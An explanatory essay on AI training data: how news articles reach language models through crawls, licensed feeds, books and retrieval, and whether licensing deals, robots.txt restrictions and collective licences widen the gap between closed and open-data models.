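# Licensed data deals and the gap between closed and open AI training corpora

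## How text reaches a model, and what "open" and "licensed" mean

A large language model is a program that learns from human-written text to produce text one token at a time. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, and an 800-word newspaper article in English contains roughly a thousand. The text a model learns from is its training corpus, and the corpora of current models contain trillions of tokens. For years, most of this text came from public web pages that developers copied without paying. Since 2023, AI companies have also signed licensing deals, which give them access to text from publishers, forums and archives in exchange for money or other benefits. Over the same period, many website owners have told the programs that collect web text not to copy their pages.

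Text can reach a model at three stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of the corpus, and the training software adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make later predictions slightly better. Later training uses far less text: sample questions with good answers, problems whose solutions a computer can check, and pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. Once the model is in service, its weights stay fixed, but the software around it can supply a document along with the user's question. That text affects only the one reply.

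### Four routes for one article

Suppose a regional newspaper posts a report on a local hospital on its website. The report would usually reach a model through a web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves copies. The developer then strips out menus and advertisements, removes duplicates and scores the remaining text for quality. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes how such scores were used for Soofi S, a model that a publicly funded German consortium trained between March and May 2026. About half of the text mixture for its first and longest training phase came from Nemotron-CC, a dataset that the chip maker NVIDIA derived from public web crawls and sorted into quality tiers. The team trained on the top tier three times and left out the medium tier, so the hospital report might be used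 three times or not at all, depending on a classifier's score. The model might also see an altered version of the report, because Nemotron-CC includes web pages that were rewritten by machine as questions and answers. Crawled text is used mostly in pretraining, though developers can also rework it into exercises for later training.

The newspaper can also supply the article itself through a data feed, in which the publisher or a database company provides clean, machine-readable text under contract, often including paywalled articles. Soofi S also has such a feed. Its developers licensed the archives of 916 German newspapers and trade publications from the commercial database Genios, which contain 193 million articles from 2010 to 2025, averaging about 300 words each. This text made up 1.3% of the first pretraining phase, and the team dropped it from the second phase, which it reserved for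 its most valuable material. If the contract allows it, a feed can also provide text for later training and for the model to consult when it answers a question.

Suppose the reporter reprints the hospital story in a collection of her journalism. A developer can buy the book, cut off the binding and scan the pages, or download a free copy from a shadow library, an online collection of pirated books and papers. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did both with millions of books, according to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in a lawsuit brought by authors. Pretraining works the same way with either copy, but the law treats them differently.

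The last route does not involve training. When a user asks an assistant why the hospital is closing a ward, the software searches the web, fetches an article and places its text beside the question, and the model writes an answer from it. Engineers call this retrieval or grounding. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag, writing in ProMarket, gives the example of a question about a Google antitrust ruling, for which Claude used about a dozen news sources in a single summary. Sag adds that such answers often quote their sources directly or paraphrase them lightly, which makes the copyright problem different from that of training. Some of the programs that fetch pages build an index in advance, as a search engine does, and others open a single page when a person asks for it.

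### What a licence permits

On 13 July 2023, OpenAI and the Associated Press announced that OpenAI would license part of the news agency's text archive, according to Fortune's *OpenAI strikes deal with Associated Press to license archive of news stories* (2023). Sag counts this as the first in a series of media deals, which later included deals with Axel Springer, News Corp and Condé Nast.

"Licensed" can mean two permissions. A training right lets a developer use text to set a model's weights. Live access lets a developer fetch, quote or summarise text when a user asks a question. *OpenAI Licenses News Archives*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes OpenAI's Associated Press contract as a two-year, non-exclusive right to train on some of the agency's text. OpenAI's contract with Axel Springer, the German publisher of Bild and Politico, let the company train on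 articles, including paywalled ones, and also summarise and link to them. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) similarly distinguishes a dataset, a curated collection transferred as a unit, from a stream, a continuous feed that the seller prices by flow or access.

When a contract for live access ends, the product stops fetching the text, but when a training license ends, the model's weights still hold whatever it learned, and there is no reliable way to remove that without retraining. Some AI companies also pay for dependable access to text, which is more basic than permission to use it. Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts, so Sag interprets Reddit's contracts with Google and OpenAI largely as payment for that access.

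### robots.txt, Common Crawl and fair use

Without a contract, a newspaper that wants to keep crawlers away starts with robots.txt, a plain text file on its website that lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each may fetch. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) dates the convention to 1994. Compliance is voluntary, and the RFC Editor's *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for these files, states that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". Blocking access requires a login, a paywall or a firewall. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), whose company sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, list in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* the separate crawler names that AI companies now publish for different jobs. At OpenAI, GPTBot collects pages for training, OAI-SearchBot builds the search index and ChatGPT-User opens pages at a user's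 request. A newspaper can therefore refuse GPTBot and admit OAI-SearchBot to ask that its pages appear in ChatGPT's answers but not in its training data. It has less control over live lookups, because OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" when a user has started the request. OpenAI's earlier wording put all three programs under the rules, but the company removed it in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. By May 2025, about 60% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, but a new rule does not affect copies that a crawler has already made.

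Many of those copies sit in Common Crawl, a free, non-profit archive of web pages that has operated since 2007 and supplies the raw material for most open corpora. Its crawler, CCBot, produces a new release about once a month, and the October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the archive as a sample of the web, so a release may contain the hospital report but not the article next to it. Common Crawl says that CCBot honours robots.txt and does not go behind paywalls. The Atlantic has accused the organisation of misleading publishers, which it denies. AI companies also use the archive, so a newspaper that blocks GPTBot but not CCBot may still end up in the corpus of a company it meant to keep out. If it blocks CCBot, its new articles will be missing from future releases for everyone, which most hurts developers who have neither their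 own web-scale crawler nor the money for a contract.

In the United States, a developer who copies the article without a licence relies on fair use, which permits some copying of protected work without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it makes something new of the original; the nature of the work, since facts get less protection than fiction; how much the developer copied; and the effect on the market for the work. A news report is mostly fact, which helps the developer, but training copies every word of it, which weighs against fair use. The market effect is harder to assess because judges have differed on whether to count the fee that the developer could have paid for a training licence. If that fee counts, every new licensing deal makes unlicensed copying look more harmful. Sag notes that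 this is circular, because whether AI companies need licences depends partly on how practical licensing is. The European Union has no general fair use doctrine. Its 2019 copyright directive lets developers mine text to which they have lawful access unless the rights holder has reserved that right, which for online text must be done in machine-readable form.

### Open weights, open data and closed models

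People can use a closed model only through its maker's service, and the maker usually doesn't disclose the training corpus. The models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. OpenAI tells website owners that it may train on pages its crawler, GPTBot, collects, but it doesn't publish a list of what it trained on.

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Droste and colleagues class Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Google's Gemma 3 as open-weight. The download does not include the training text. Droste and colleagues complain that most open releases document their training with little more than a total token count. Someone who has the weights can test how the model behaves, but cannot look up whether the hospital report was in its corpus or under what permission it was used.

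An open-data model comes with that information, because its makers also publish the corpus or describe it in full. The current example is Apertus 1.5, which Swiss public research institutions released in 2026 in two sizes. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5* that the team started from its 2025 models, which had learned from 15 trillion tokens of documented text, and continued pretraining on a further 2 to 4 trillion tokens of text, images and audio before the later stages of training. Every training dataset is available for download. Unlike most developers, the project excludes material under restrictive licences and applies crawler refusals retroactively, so if a newspaper has blocked AI crawlers, the project also removes its pages from older crawls.

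Soofi S falls between these categories. Its developers list every source with its token count, but they are not allowed to redistribute the Genios newspaper text, so an outsider could rebuild about 99% of the mixture and would have to buy the rest. This is enough to meet the AI definition of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, because that definition accepts data that developers describe but cannot share. Soofi S does not meet stricter European proposals, which would require every training token to be redistributable. The conflict will recur wherever a licence allows training but forbids republication, because a developer of open models who can afford the text still cannot keep the corpus fully open.

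Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones, and that the most capable models are closed. People disagree about how much of this gap comes from data, and in particular whether paid deals and websites closing off access now give a few rich companies the best text and leave developers of open models with worse text. Some think they do, because only large firms can afford the contracts. On this view, the 78 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call a "relatively concentrated market" are becoming a data moat, a lasting advantage from data that rivals cannot get. Others expect the same market to open up to small developers through collective licences, which one body sells on standard terms to any buyer. A third view, close to Sag's, is that publishers' archives are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens on the open web, so the deals explain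 little of the gap.

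## The case that licensing deals concentrate good data in a few firms

Christian Peukert, an economist, and Kristelia García, a copyright scholar, argued in essays for the ProMarket symposium that Sag also contributed to that the deals create a data moat. In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Courtney Radsch (2026), a journalism scholar at an anti-monopoly think tank, places the deals in a wider account of how the largest technology companies profit from data. All three accept that the deals bring money to some publishers, but they worry about the effect on competition between AI developers.

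Peukert begins with the shift from free copying to contracts, each of which sets who may train on a body of text and on what terms. He expects the resulting patchwork of contracts to favor firms that already have money and lawyers.

### What a contract costs per user

Some of the cost of a deal is the same for every buyer. Someone has to find the owner, agree terms, audit the material and convert it into a form the training software can use. Peukert points out that this takes specialised staff. The buyer also has to pay the fee. García's main example is OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, reportedly worth $250 million over five years.

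The News Corp contract costs $50 million a year. For a buyer with 500 million users, that is 10 cents per user per year. A startup with 500,000 users would pay $100 per user for the same contract, or five months' income from a customer on a $20 monthly subscription. Ten contracts of that size with different publishers would cost the large firm $1 per user and the startup $1,000. The user counts and the equal price are assumptions, and a publisher might accept less from a small buyer. But a startup also has less to offer besides money. García notes that large AI companies offer privileged access to their newest tools as part of their bids.

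Companies that oppose compulsory payment have made similar points to the US government. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, estimated that any licensing system with more than negligible payments would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a May 2025 report on AI training. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, warned that deals could be too expensive for all but the largest companies and still pay individual creators almost nothing. Both firms benefit if training stays free. The Office, which had no such stake, agreed that licensing "will always be easier for those with deeper pockets", and that this advantage increases with the number of works. It added that smaller developers may spend more on computing power than on licences, and it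 left the competition problem to antitrust law.

### Terms that favour the first buyers

García describes the deals as exclusive, and Peukert warns that one long contract could keep decades of news reporting or scientific literature from rivals. But Radsch reviewed the parties' disclosures and found exclusivity "extraordinarily rare". She also concedes that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive as long as other developers can license it too.

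The argument is stronger when it rests on advantages short of exclusivity, such as the early access and volume discounts that Peukert mentions. Radsch adds bundling, in which an AI company pays a publisher partly in credits for its own software, or ties access to a dataset to its own cloud service. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so a publisher that took OpenAI credits and built OpenAI's tools into its products may have come to depend on Microsoft's servers as well. The publisher could still sell a second licence to another company, but it would have reasons to favour its first partner.

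Reddit is the clearest example of preferential access. After its deal with Google, the forum blocked other search engines' crawlers, and for a time only Google could show current Reddit discussions in its results. The deal gave Google an advantage in search and live access but not exclusive training rights, since OpenAI also has a contract with Reddit.

Secrecy helps the early buyers too. Confidentiality clauses keep publishers from comparing offers and newcomers from learning the going price. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) analysed 73 public data deals and found that many had unclear terms. Most of the value went to aggregators, the companies that gather other people's work, while documented royalties to creators rounded to zero.

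Peukert therefore expects a "dual consolidation", with fewer large publishers selling and fewer large AI firms buying. Negotiating with one national newspaper group costs much less per article than negotiating with a thousand local papers, so the big buyers deal with the big sellers. Radsch describes the same division in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026). Major publishers have confidential deals, intermediaries sell access on behalf of others, and local, specialised and non-English outlets are almost entirely absent. According to the Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*, she and Karina Montoya based this on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing startups. Radsch doubts that the intermediaries will stay independent, because most run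 on venture capital and could be bought by the technology companies they are supposed to protect publishers from. She also expects today's prices and contract terms to be hard to change once the industry treats them as normal.

### Ageing text and growing leads

Peukert argues that a newcomer cannot catch up by buying an archive once, because data loses value as the world changes. He and his colleagues ran a large field experiment on personalised news recommendations, which use a reader's past clicks to choose stories. After a day and a half without fresh clicks, the benefit of personalisation had fallen to zero. Click histories age far faster than the text in a training corpus, and Peukert acknowledges that few fields move as quickly as daily news. A model can learn grammar or the history of Rome from older text. The experiment is more relevant to products that answer questions on current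 events, where a developer has to keep paying for new data.

García argues almost the reverse about archives, that text from before about 2022 becomes more valuable with age because readers can be fairly sure that people wrote it. Machine-written text has been spreading across the web since then, and researchers have warned of model collapse, in which models that learn mostly from the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Peukert's and García's arguments are compatible, and if both hold, a newcomer who relies on the free web would lack both the clean archives and the steady supply of new reporting that a paying firm can buy.

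Feedback can then widen the gap. A firm with better text trains a better model, which attracts more users, who bring in revenue and leave a record of their questions and the answers they liked. The firm can spend the revenue on more licences and use the record to improve the next model. Economists call a market like this prone to tipping, because a modest lead can grow until one firm holds most of it. Peukert thinks AI is such a market, and that the next challenger would lack both the users and the data.

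Radsch gives licensed text a smaller role in this process, calling it an "amplifier" of data that the largest firms already hold. Google has more than 500 million users on each of 15 products, and what it learns from one can improve the others. It can train on YouTube's videos while telling other companies that doing so breaks its terms of service. On this account, the News Corp archive alone would not make a small firm competitive, and it is worth more to a company that can combine it with billions of search queries. Radsch doubts that synthetic data, text generated by models, would help rivals overcome this disadvantage. Good synthetic text requires a strong model, and strong models have so far learned from large amounts of human text.

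Peukert also describes a feedback loop involving writers. If they see AI companies profiting from their work and feel excluded, they may publish less or put their work behind paywalls. Smaller developers then have to train on older and narrower text, their models fall behind, and some leave the market. With fewer developers left, users pay more for AI services and publishers get less for their licences. Peukert does not measure how far this prediction has already come true.

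### García's enclosure loop

García calls her version of the cycle the "digital enclosure loop". Her example is a streaming platform that makes its own programmes and has an AI developer as a partner. The platform keeps its films, series and podcasts exclusive, so people subscribe to see them. As they watch, the platform collects records of their habits and preferences that nobody else has. The AI partner trains on both the programmes and the viewing records to build a system that can recommend titles, produce subtitles and translations, and perhaps generate new programmes for the same audience. The platform adds these features to its service, which attracts more subscribers, and their viewing produces more records. A rival streaming company has neither the programmes nor the improved system, and a rival AI developer cannot get the training material.

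The example is hypothetical, though García points to Netflix's recommendation engine as an advantage that could grow in this way. For text, the closest real case is X, formerly Twitter, which García also mentions. Elon Musk's AI company xAI trained its model Grok on posts from X and later acquired the platform, and X has restricted other companies' use of its posts for AI training. This loop depends on common ownership of the platform and the model, so it would continue even if every publisher's archive were open to all buyers. García proposes a compulsory licence that would take effect some months after an exclusive deal, and Peukert calls for a statutory or collective licence. Both proposals address contracts rather than common ownership.

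### An extra barrier for open developers

All of this applies to any small AI company, but a developer who wants to publish a corpus or a model's weights also faces two problems that money does not fully solve.

A publisher that sells its archive to AI companies will rarely let one buyer post it online for free, because later buyers would have no reason to pay. The Soofi S team ran into this problem with its German newspaper archive. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of openness for datasets. The paper followed a June 2024 meeting held by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models and datasets. The lowest level requires enough documentation for outsiders to rebuild a similar corpus. The middle level adds a free download, and the highest also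 lets anyone use, change and share everything in the corpus. Data from private agreements does not meet even the lowest level, because outsiders cannot get it. This standard is stricter than the definition under which Soofi S counts as open source.

Using the text without a licence is riskier for open-data developers, because they publish a copy that the owner can find, while a closed developer can keep its copy on its own servers. EleutherAI and its partners acknowledge in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) that unlicensed text "heavily limits" what developers can share. They cite the Pile, an earlier EleutherAI corpus that copyright owners targeted with takedown notices, which are formal demands under US law that a website remove infringing material. Baack and colleagues report that developers, including public-interest ones, often give the threat of lawsuits as their reason for disclosing less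 about their data.

Even free licences can conflict with an open release. Some Creative Commons licences, standard terms that let anyone reuse a work, carry a "share-alike" condition requiring anything derived from the work to be available on the same terms. The team behind a Dutch language model leaves such text out of its corpus (*GPT-NL Public Corpus*, 2026). No court has settled whether a trained model counts as a derivative of its corpus, but the team assumes that it does.

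Even when a book is in the public domain, whoever holds the scans can restrict access to them. Google scanned a large share of the world's digitised books in partnership with libraries, and together they hold the files. Baack and colleagues note that nobody can download these scans in bulk, even for titles that Google considers to be in the public domain. Institutions that do grant access often require a contract limiting what the recipient can do with the scans. Baack and colleagues ask, without answering, how open projects could persuade cultural institutions to work with them instead of signing exclusive agreements with large technology firms.

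The second problem is measuring use. The maker of a closed model handles every request, so it can pay a publisher per answer or share its revenue. Ed Newton-Rex, who founded a body that certifies AI models trained on licensed material, recommended revenue sharing to the U.S. Copyright Office because small companies could then license work without paying up front. Neither method helps a developer who publishes weights, because other people run the model on their own machines and the developer sees neither their requests nor their income. Meta, which released its Llama models this way, told the Copyright Office that no company could afford fees based on what third parties do with its models, and that even tracking the use would be impracticable. Meta had an interest in avoiding fees, but its point about tracking holds for any downloadable model. A flat fee would remove the need to track use,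 but a publisher that accepted one would give up payment from everyone who later built on the weights, and would probably charge more to make up for it.

Developers may be unable to license most of a training corpus at any price. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit that publishes both its models and their training text, argued this in its *Response to Notice of Inquiry and Request for Comments* (2023). Its Dolma corpus had more than five billion documents, and AI2 said it could not identify all the authors, let alone ask them for permission. Researchers had found 228 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, about 7% of Dolma's 3,084 billion, and AI2 predicted that a model trained only on that text would be less capable. The supply of such text has since grown, and the Common Pile alone holds eight terabytes. AI2 relied on fair use for the rest, so it had to publicly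 defend a practice that closed developers could follow without disclosing their corpora.

### What has to be true for the moat to exist

The argument depends on the deals including training rights, because a company that buys only live access doesn't get a better model from it. Radsch says the deals often combine training with live access.

The argument also assumes that rivals cannot get equivalent text elsewhere, such as from an old web crawl, a second non-exclusive licence, or another newspaper that reported the same events. It further assumes that the text makes the model noticeably better. García largely takes this for granted, reasoning that a model's quality depends on the quality and scale of its training data. If News Corp's articles made no measurable difference to OpenAI's models, the $250 million might still have bought live access or protection from a lawsuit, but it would not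 have given OpenAI a better model to attract more users.

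## The case that a licensing market can serve small developers too

Publishers' groups and the organisations that sell licences for them see the same contracts as the first sales in a market that will later serve buyers of every size. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), a US advocacy group for copyright owners, told the New York court hearing the lawsuits against OpenAI that "robust licensing markets" for AI training already exist. The group keeps a running list of agreements, *AI Licensing* (Copyright Alliance, 2025), and its brief cites seven deals as examples. Four cover music, one covers photographs, and the other two are OpenAI's contract with Axel Springer and Amazon's with The New York Times. The buyer negotiated its own terms in all seven, so the deals show that owners will sell but are little evidence on whether a small developer could afford to buy. The group also has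 a legal reason to describe the market as healthy, since a working market weakens a fair use defence.

The U.S. Copyright Office, which has no such stake, also preferred a voluntary market. In its May 2025 report, the Office warned that licensing is easier for buyers with more money, but it recommended letting the market develop for now without government intervention.

### Why rights holders say payment helps developers

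Their first argument is about supply. Search engines copied a little of each page and sent readers to the website, which earned money from the visit. AI answers often remove the visit. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that a third of users say they consistently click on the sources in AI search answers, while 28% say they rarely or never do. In an interview with the institute, Doug Leeds, co-founder of the non-profit Really Simple Licensing (RSL), compared AI crawlers to Napster, the service that let people copy music for free around 2000. Leeds called it a parasite that would have killed the industry it fed on. In a law journal article, Fagan (2026) connects the fall in traffic to a wave of paywalls, restrictions and lawsuits, just as AI developers have come to depend more on good text.

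If that is right, open developers, who rely most on pages that anyone can read, should want publishers to get paid. Some support comes from Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), who do not sell licences and write for Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, and Creative Commons, which publishes free licences. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, they report that online information has already become measurably less open and that owners are more likely to hold back their most valuable material. But they blame the AI companies' exclusive agreements as well as the publishers' defences.

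The RSL standard is meant to give publishers an alternative to blocking crawlers. In *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, evidence submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in January 2026, the RSL Collective complained that robots.txt can only let a crawler in or keep it out. An RSL file can set different terms for training, search indexing and AI summaries, and for commercial, non-commercial and educational users. A newspaper could therefore charge OpenAI for training and let a university train for free. The newspaper wouldn't have to do this, though, and it might hesitate if the university planned to publish the model's weights, since companies could then use the model too.

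Payment also has to reach writers. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports on legal research showing that fees under the EU's rules go to whoever holds the rights, which may be a publisher rather than the author. Jia and colleagues likewise found that documented royalties to creators rounded to zero. A newspaper can still use the money to keep reporters on staff, but a freelance writer who gets none of it has no new reason to publish openly.

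The second argument is that licensed text is lawful and better. In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, written for the Copyright Alliance, Kupferschmid (2026) counts more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies. A developer with permission can avoid the risk of such a suit, and RSL says its system can give auditors a record of each permission. This could be especially useful to open developers, who are easy to sue because they disclose their sources, although most paid licences would still stop them from republishing the text. On quality, Tracey Armstrong, head of the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), a US licensing body, said in a UN discussion that AI systems should use "the best available content" and offered opt-in collective licences as the way to get it (Armstrong, 2025). The RSL Collective promises access to paywalled articles, books and datasets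 that crawlers cannot reach. Both organisations would earn fees from these sales, and only training experiments can establish how much better the resulting models are.

### Collective licences

The case that licensing can serve small developers depends mainly on reducing the cost of making deals. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025) describes voluntary collective licences, in which one body negotiates rates and terms for many owners, some of whom can decide whether to join after the negotiation. US songwriters have long sold rights this way through organisations such as ASCAP and BMI. If 100 AI developers each wanted text from 3,000 publishers, separate deals would take 300,000 contracts, but dealing through a single collective would take 3,100. The saving matters most to startups without a licensing department.

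CCC sells the most explicit training licence, which it announced in March 2025 (CCC, 2025). A year later it had four AI licences, including one with pay-per-use rights for summaries, according to PPC Land's *CCC launches four AI licensing options including pay per use for universities* (2026). Suppose a startup wants to build an assistant for hospital pharmacists. It first subscribes to the journals it needs, because CCC's *AI Systems Training License* (2026) grants rights only in content that the buyer already purchases or subscribes to. It then buys the licence, trains on the articles and offers the assistant to hospitals, and CCC distributes royalties to the publishers. The startup therefore has to pay for both the subscriptions and the licence, while a company that already has large subscriptions needs to buy only the licence.

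The licence also covers foundation models. In its answers to buyers' questions, CCC gives the example of an organisation that trains one and offers it to the public on the web, or licenses or sells it to others. It is less clear whether the licence covers weights that anyone can download for free, because CCC's overview permits use of the trained system "as a service", and someone who runs a downloaded model on a laptop is not using a service. CCC gives no price in the overview and names no buyer.

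RSL began in September 2025 with a technical standard and a collective. RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) introduced the standard, which lets a website add its licensing terms to robots.txt. The site can allow free use, require credit, or charge by subscription, per page crawled, or per answer that uses its content. A publisher can also join the collective for free and still make its own deals. The collective offers AI companies one blanket licence for its members' content.

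In November 2026 the collective took the name Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) and announced its first customer, Yahoo, which will pay for content used in the answers of its AI search tool, Scout. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 media brands and other content owners backed the launch. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee based on its revenue, though Leeds, who also co-founded the ILC, would not disclose the amount. Leeds said that the percentage rises with revenue, so a new company would start with a small bill.

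This would address the problem of fixed fees. A contract the size of News Corp's, for example, would cost a small startup $100 per user each year. Guaglione also cites the consultancy Mather Economics, which estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. At those rates, the startup would owe $36 to $84 a year for a customer paying $20 a month, and would get the whole pool of publishers in return. Mather's range comes from a model built on the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic and is not the ILC's price list, so the actual rate could be much lower. Digiday earlier reported that Leeds also expected minimum thresholds, and a high minimum would bring back the fixed cost that the percentage was meant to remove.

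The ILC divides the money according to how each AI product uses the content. An article that the software displays and credits earns more than one it uses to check a fact (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Tracking use this way is feasible for live access, because the software has a record of the pages it fetched. It is much harder for training, where thousands of documents may have influenced the same sentence. Yet RSL Collective's *Collective License* offers a training option that charges royalties each time an AI application uses the content to generate a result. A developer who publishes weights couldn't report those results even if someone solved the attribution problem.

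A collective can also fail to find buyers. Denmark's DPCMO, set up in 2021, represents almost the entire Danish news industry. According to the Reuters Institute, it has interim agreements with Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant for the snippets in search results, although it still disagrees with Google about the price. DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant are far smaller than Google, which supports the argument that a collective will deal with small buyers. But most large generative AI companies have refused to pay, and in February 2026 the collective announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on Danish articles.

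The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, in February 2026 to develop common technical standards and a licensing framework. Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, reports that more than 40 members joined in October, including The Atlantic and The Economist. SPUR does not sell licences, and members still negotiate their own deals. Common standards could make it cheaper for a startup to work with many publishers, but SPUR aims to get its members a fair price from large AI companies, and a startup may still find that price too high.

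### Marketplaces and pay-per-crawl

A marketplace lists content from many owners and lets buyers pay for what they use. Microsoft has built one for publishers. MediaPost's *Microsoft AI Licensing Content Framework Gives Publishers Revenue Stream* reports that the marketplace has begun to bring in partners such as Yahoo and may later work with other companies' AI systems. Startups including TollBit, ScalePost and Created by Humans run others. Created by Humans licenses books for training and other uses.

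Some marketplace companies are also buyers. ProRata makes a search box that publishers put on their sites to answer readers' questions from licensed articles. It pays half of the search box's advertising revenue to the publishers whose text contributed to each answer, in proportion to how much it contributed. More than 200 content partners with almost 1,500 publications have signed up, so a publisher can earn money from a question asked on a competitor's site. ProRata also made a deal with the Danish collective for a chatbot that uses only licensed content. In that deal a small AI company bought from a collective, but it bought live access.

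Dow Jones, a News Corp subsidiary, runs a marketplace for businesses through its Factiva news database. Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers* attributes smaller publishers' new income mainly to corporate systems that retrieve articles when an employee asks a question.

Pay-per-crawl charges a crawler for each page it copies. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, started blocking AI crawlers by default in mid-2025 and opened a pay-per-crawl marketplace, as Radsch recounts for Brookings. In the launch version, the site owner sets a price per request. If a crawler has agreed to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page and collects the money for the owner. Otherwise, it sends back the price and a "payment required" code. The fee pays for a copy of the page, but the site's terms, which the owner can state through RSL, determine whether the buyer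 may train on it.

The cost of pay-per-crawl depends on how much text a developer needs. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per page, a startup that wants a million pages about plumbing regulations would pay $1,000. Copying the 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 release would cost $2.16 million, and every monthly release would bring a new bill. At one cent per page, a single release would cost $21.6 million. A non-profit that gives its archive away has no customers to recover that from. Pay-per-crawl could therefore help a small company with a narrow product, but if most sites started to charge, it could make a general open corpus harder to build.

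### Who has bought training rights

| Scheme | How the price works | Does it cover training? | Buyers announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC training licence | Not published in CCC's overview | Yes, for content the buyer already pays for | None named in the overview |
| RSL and ILC | Share of revenue, rate undisclosed | RSL offers a training option, but Yahoo is paying for use in AI answers | Yahoo |
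| DPCMO (Denmark) | Negotiated for the whole industry | Its mandate includes training | Five search engines, for snippets; ProRata, for a chatbot |
| ProRata | Half of advertising revenue goes to publishers | The payments are for answers | ProRata is itself the buyer |
| Cloudflare pay-per-crawl | The site sets a price per page | Depends on the site's terms | Individual crawler operators |

No small developer of language models is among the announced buyers of training rights through these collectives, and no published price would let such a developer work out the cost. Yahoo is a weak example of a newcomer. It has been in search for more than 30 years, was among RSL's first supporters and had a representative on its technical steering committee. It is also a large publisher, so it may benefit from the fees that other AI companies pay.

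The two closest cases come from outside the collectives. The developers of Soofi S licensed their whole German newspaper archive from one database company, which supports the rights holders' argument that an intermediary can save a small buyer hundreds of negotiations. But Soofi S had public funding, and the archive was only a small part of its corpus. Bria, a startup, has trained its image models since 2023 on pictures licensed from stock agencies such as Getty Images, which owns a minority stake in the company. Getty's investment may have made the pictures easier to get, and stock agencies already had large catalogues with clear ownership, which web text rarely has.

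Digiday reports that when Bria moved into news, it made a deal with the News/Media Alliance that pays publishers according to how often their content powers AI answers. The alliance supplies a standard template, which saves both sides a series of meetings. Here too, the payment is for answers rather than training, and the wider market may be moving the same way. Rob Kelly, who tracks licensing agreements, had logged 99 by September 2026 and said in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that training was becoming less common in them.

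The evidence so far supports the rights holders' case on live access. Small search engines and startups can get licensed text for their answers, often without a large payment up front. The collectives have also made offers for training, but a small developer would have to trust that they are affordable.

### When the marketplace owner also builds models

Radsch objects that publishers now depend on the companies that caused their problem. AI answers from Google and Microsoft reduce visits to news sites, the sites need licensing income to replace the lost advertising, and a growing share of that income passes through systems that the same large companies run. Radsch calls this the "publisher double bind". Each company can benefit without an exclusive contract, because it can set the technical standard everyone else has to follow and see data that its partners cannot. A small developer that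 buys text in Microsoft's marketplace may also be showing a competitor which publishers matter to its product and how much it can pay.

Supporters of collective licensing can reply that publishers do not have to use a competitor's marketplace. Content owners created the ILC as a non-profit, and Schwartz quotes Leeds contrasting it with a "black-box payment experiment". RSL's standard is open and, according to its evidence to the Lords, works without a central authority. RSL and CCC both let members sell elsewhere, so a publisher that dislikes Microsoft's terms can offer the same archive through another seller. MediaPost also reports that Microsoft has begun to admit partners, which suggests that its marketplace will supply more than Microsoft's own products.

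This answers the publishers' half of the objection better than the developers' half. A collective run by publishers has no rival chatbot to protect, but it has a reason to keep prices high. RSL says it wants to increase publishers' bargaining power. A body strong enough to make OpenAI pay could also overcharge a startup, which has less money to fight a lawsuit and fewer alternatives. Leeds's rising percentage would protect small buyers if the ILC applies it to training as well as answers. Leeds told Digiday that the collective planned to publish its licensing agreement, which would let a startup check its rate before it negotiates.

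## The case that publisher deals explain little of the gap

Sag argues in the ProMarket essay that AI companies could never license enough text to do without fair use. The same argument weakens the idea of a data moat, because if the deals cover only a small fraction of a training corpus, they probably explain little of the gap between the best closed models and those anyone can download.

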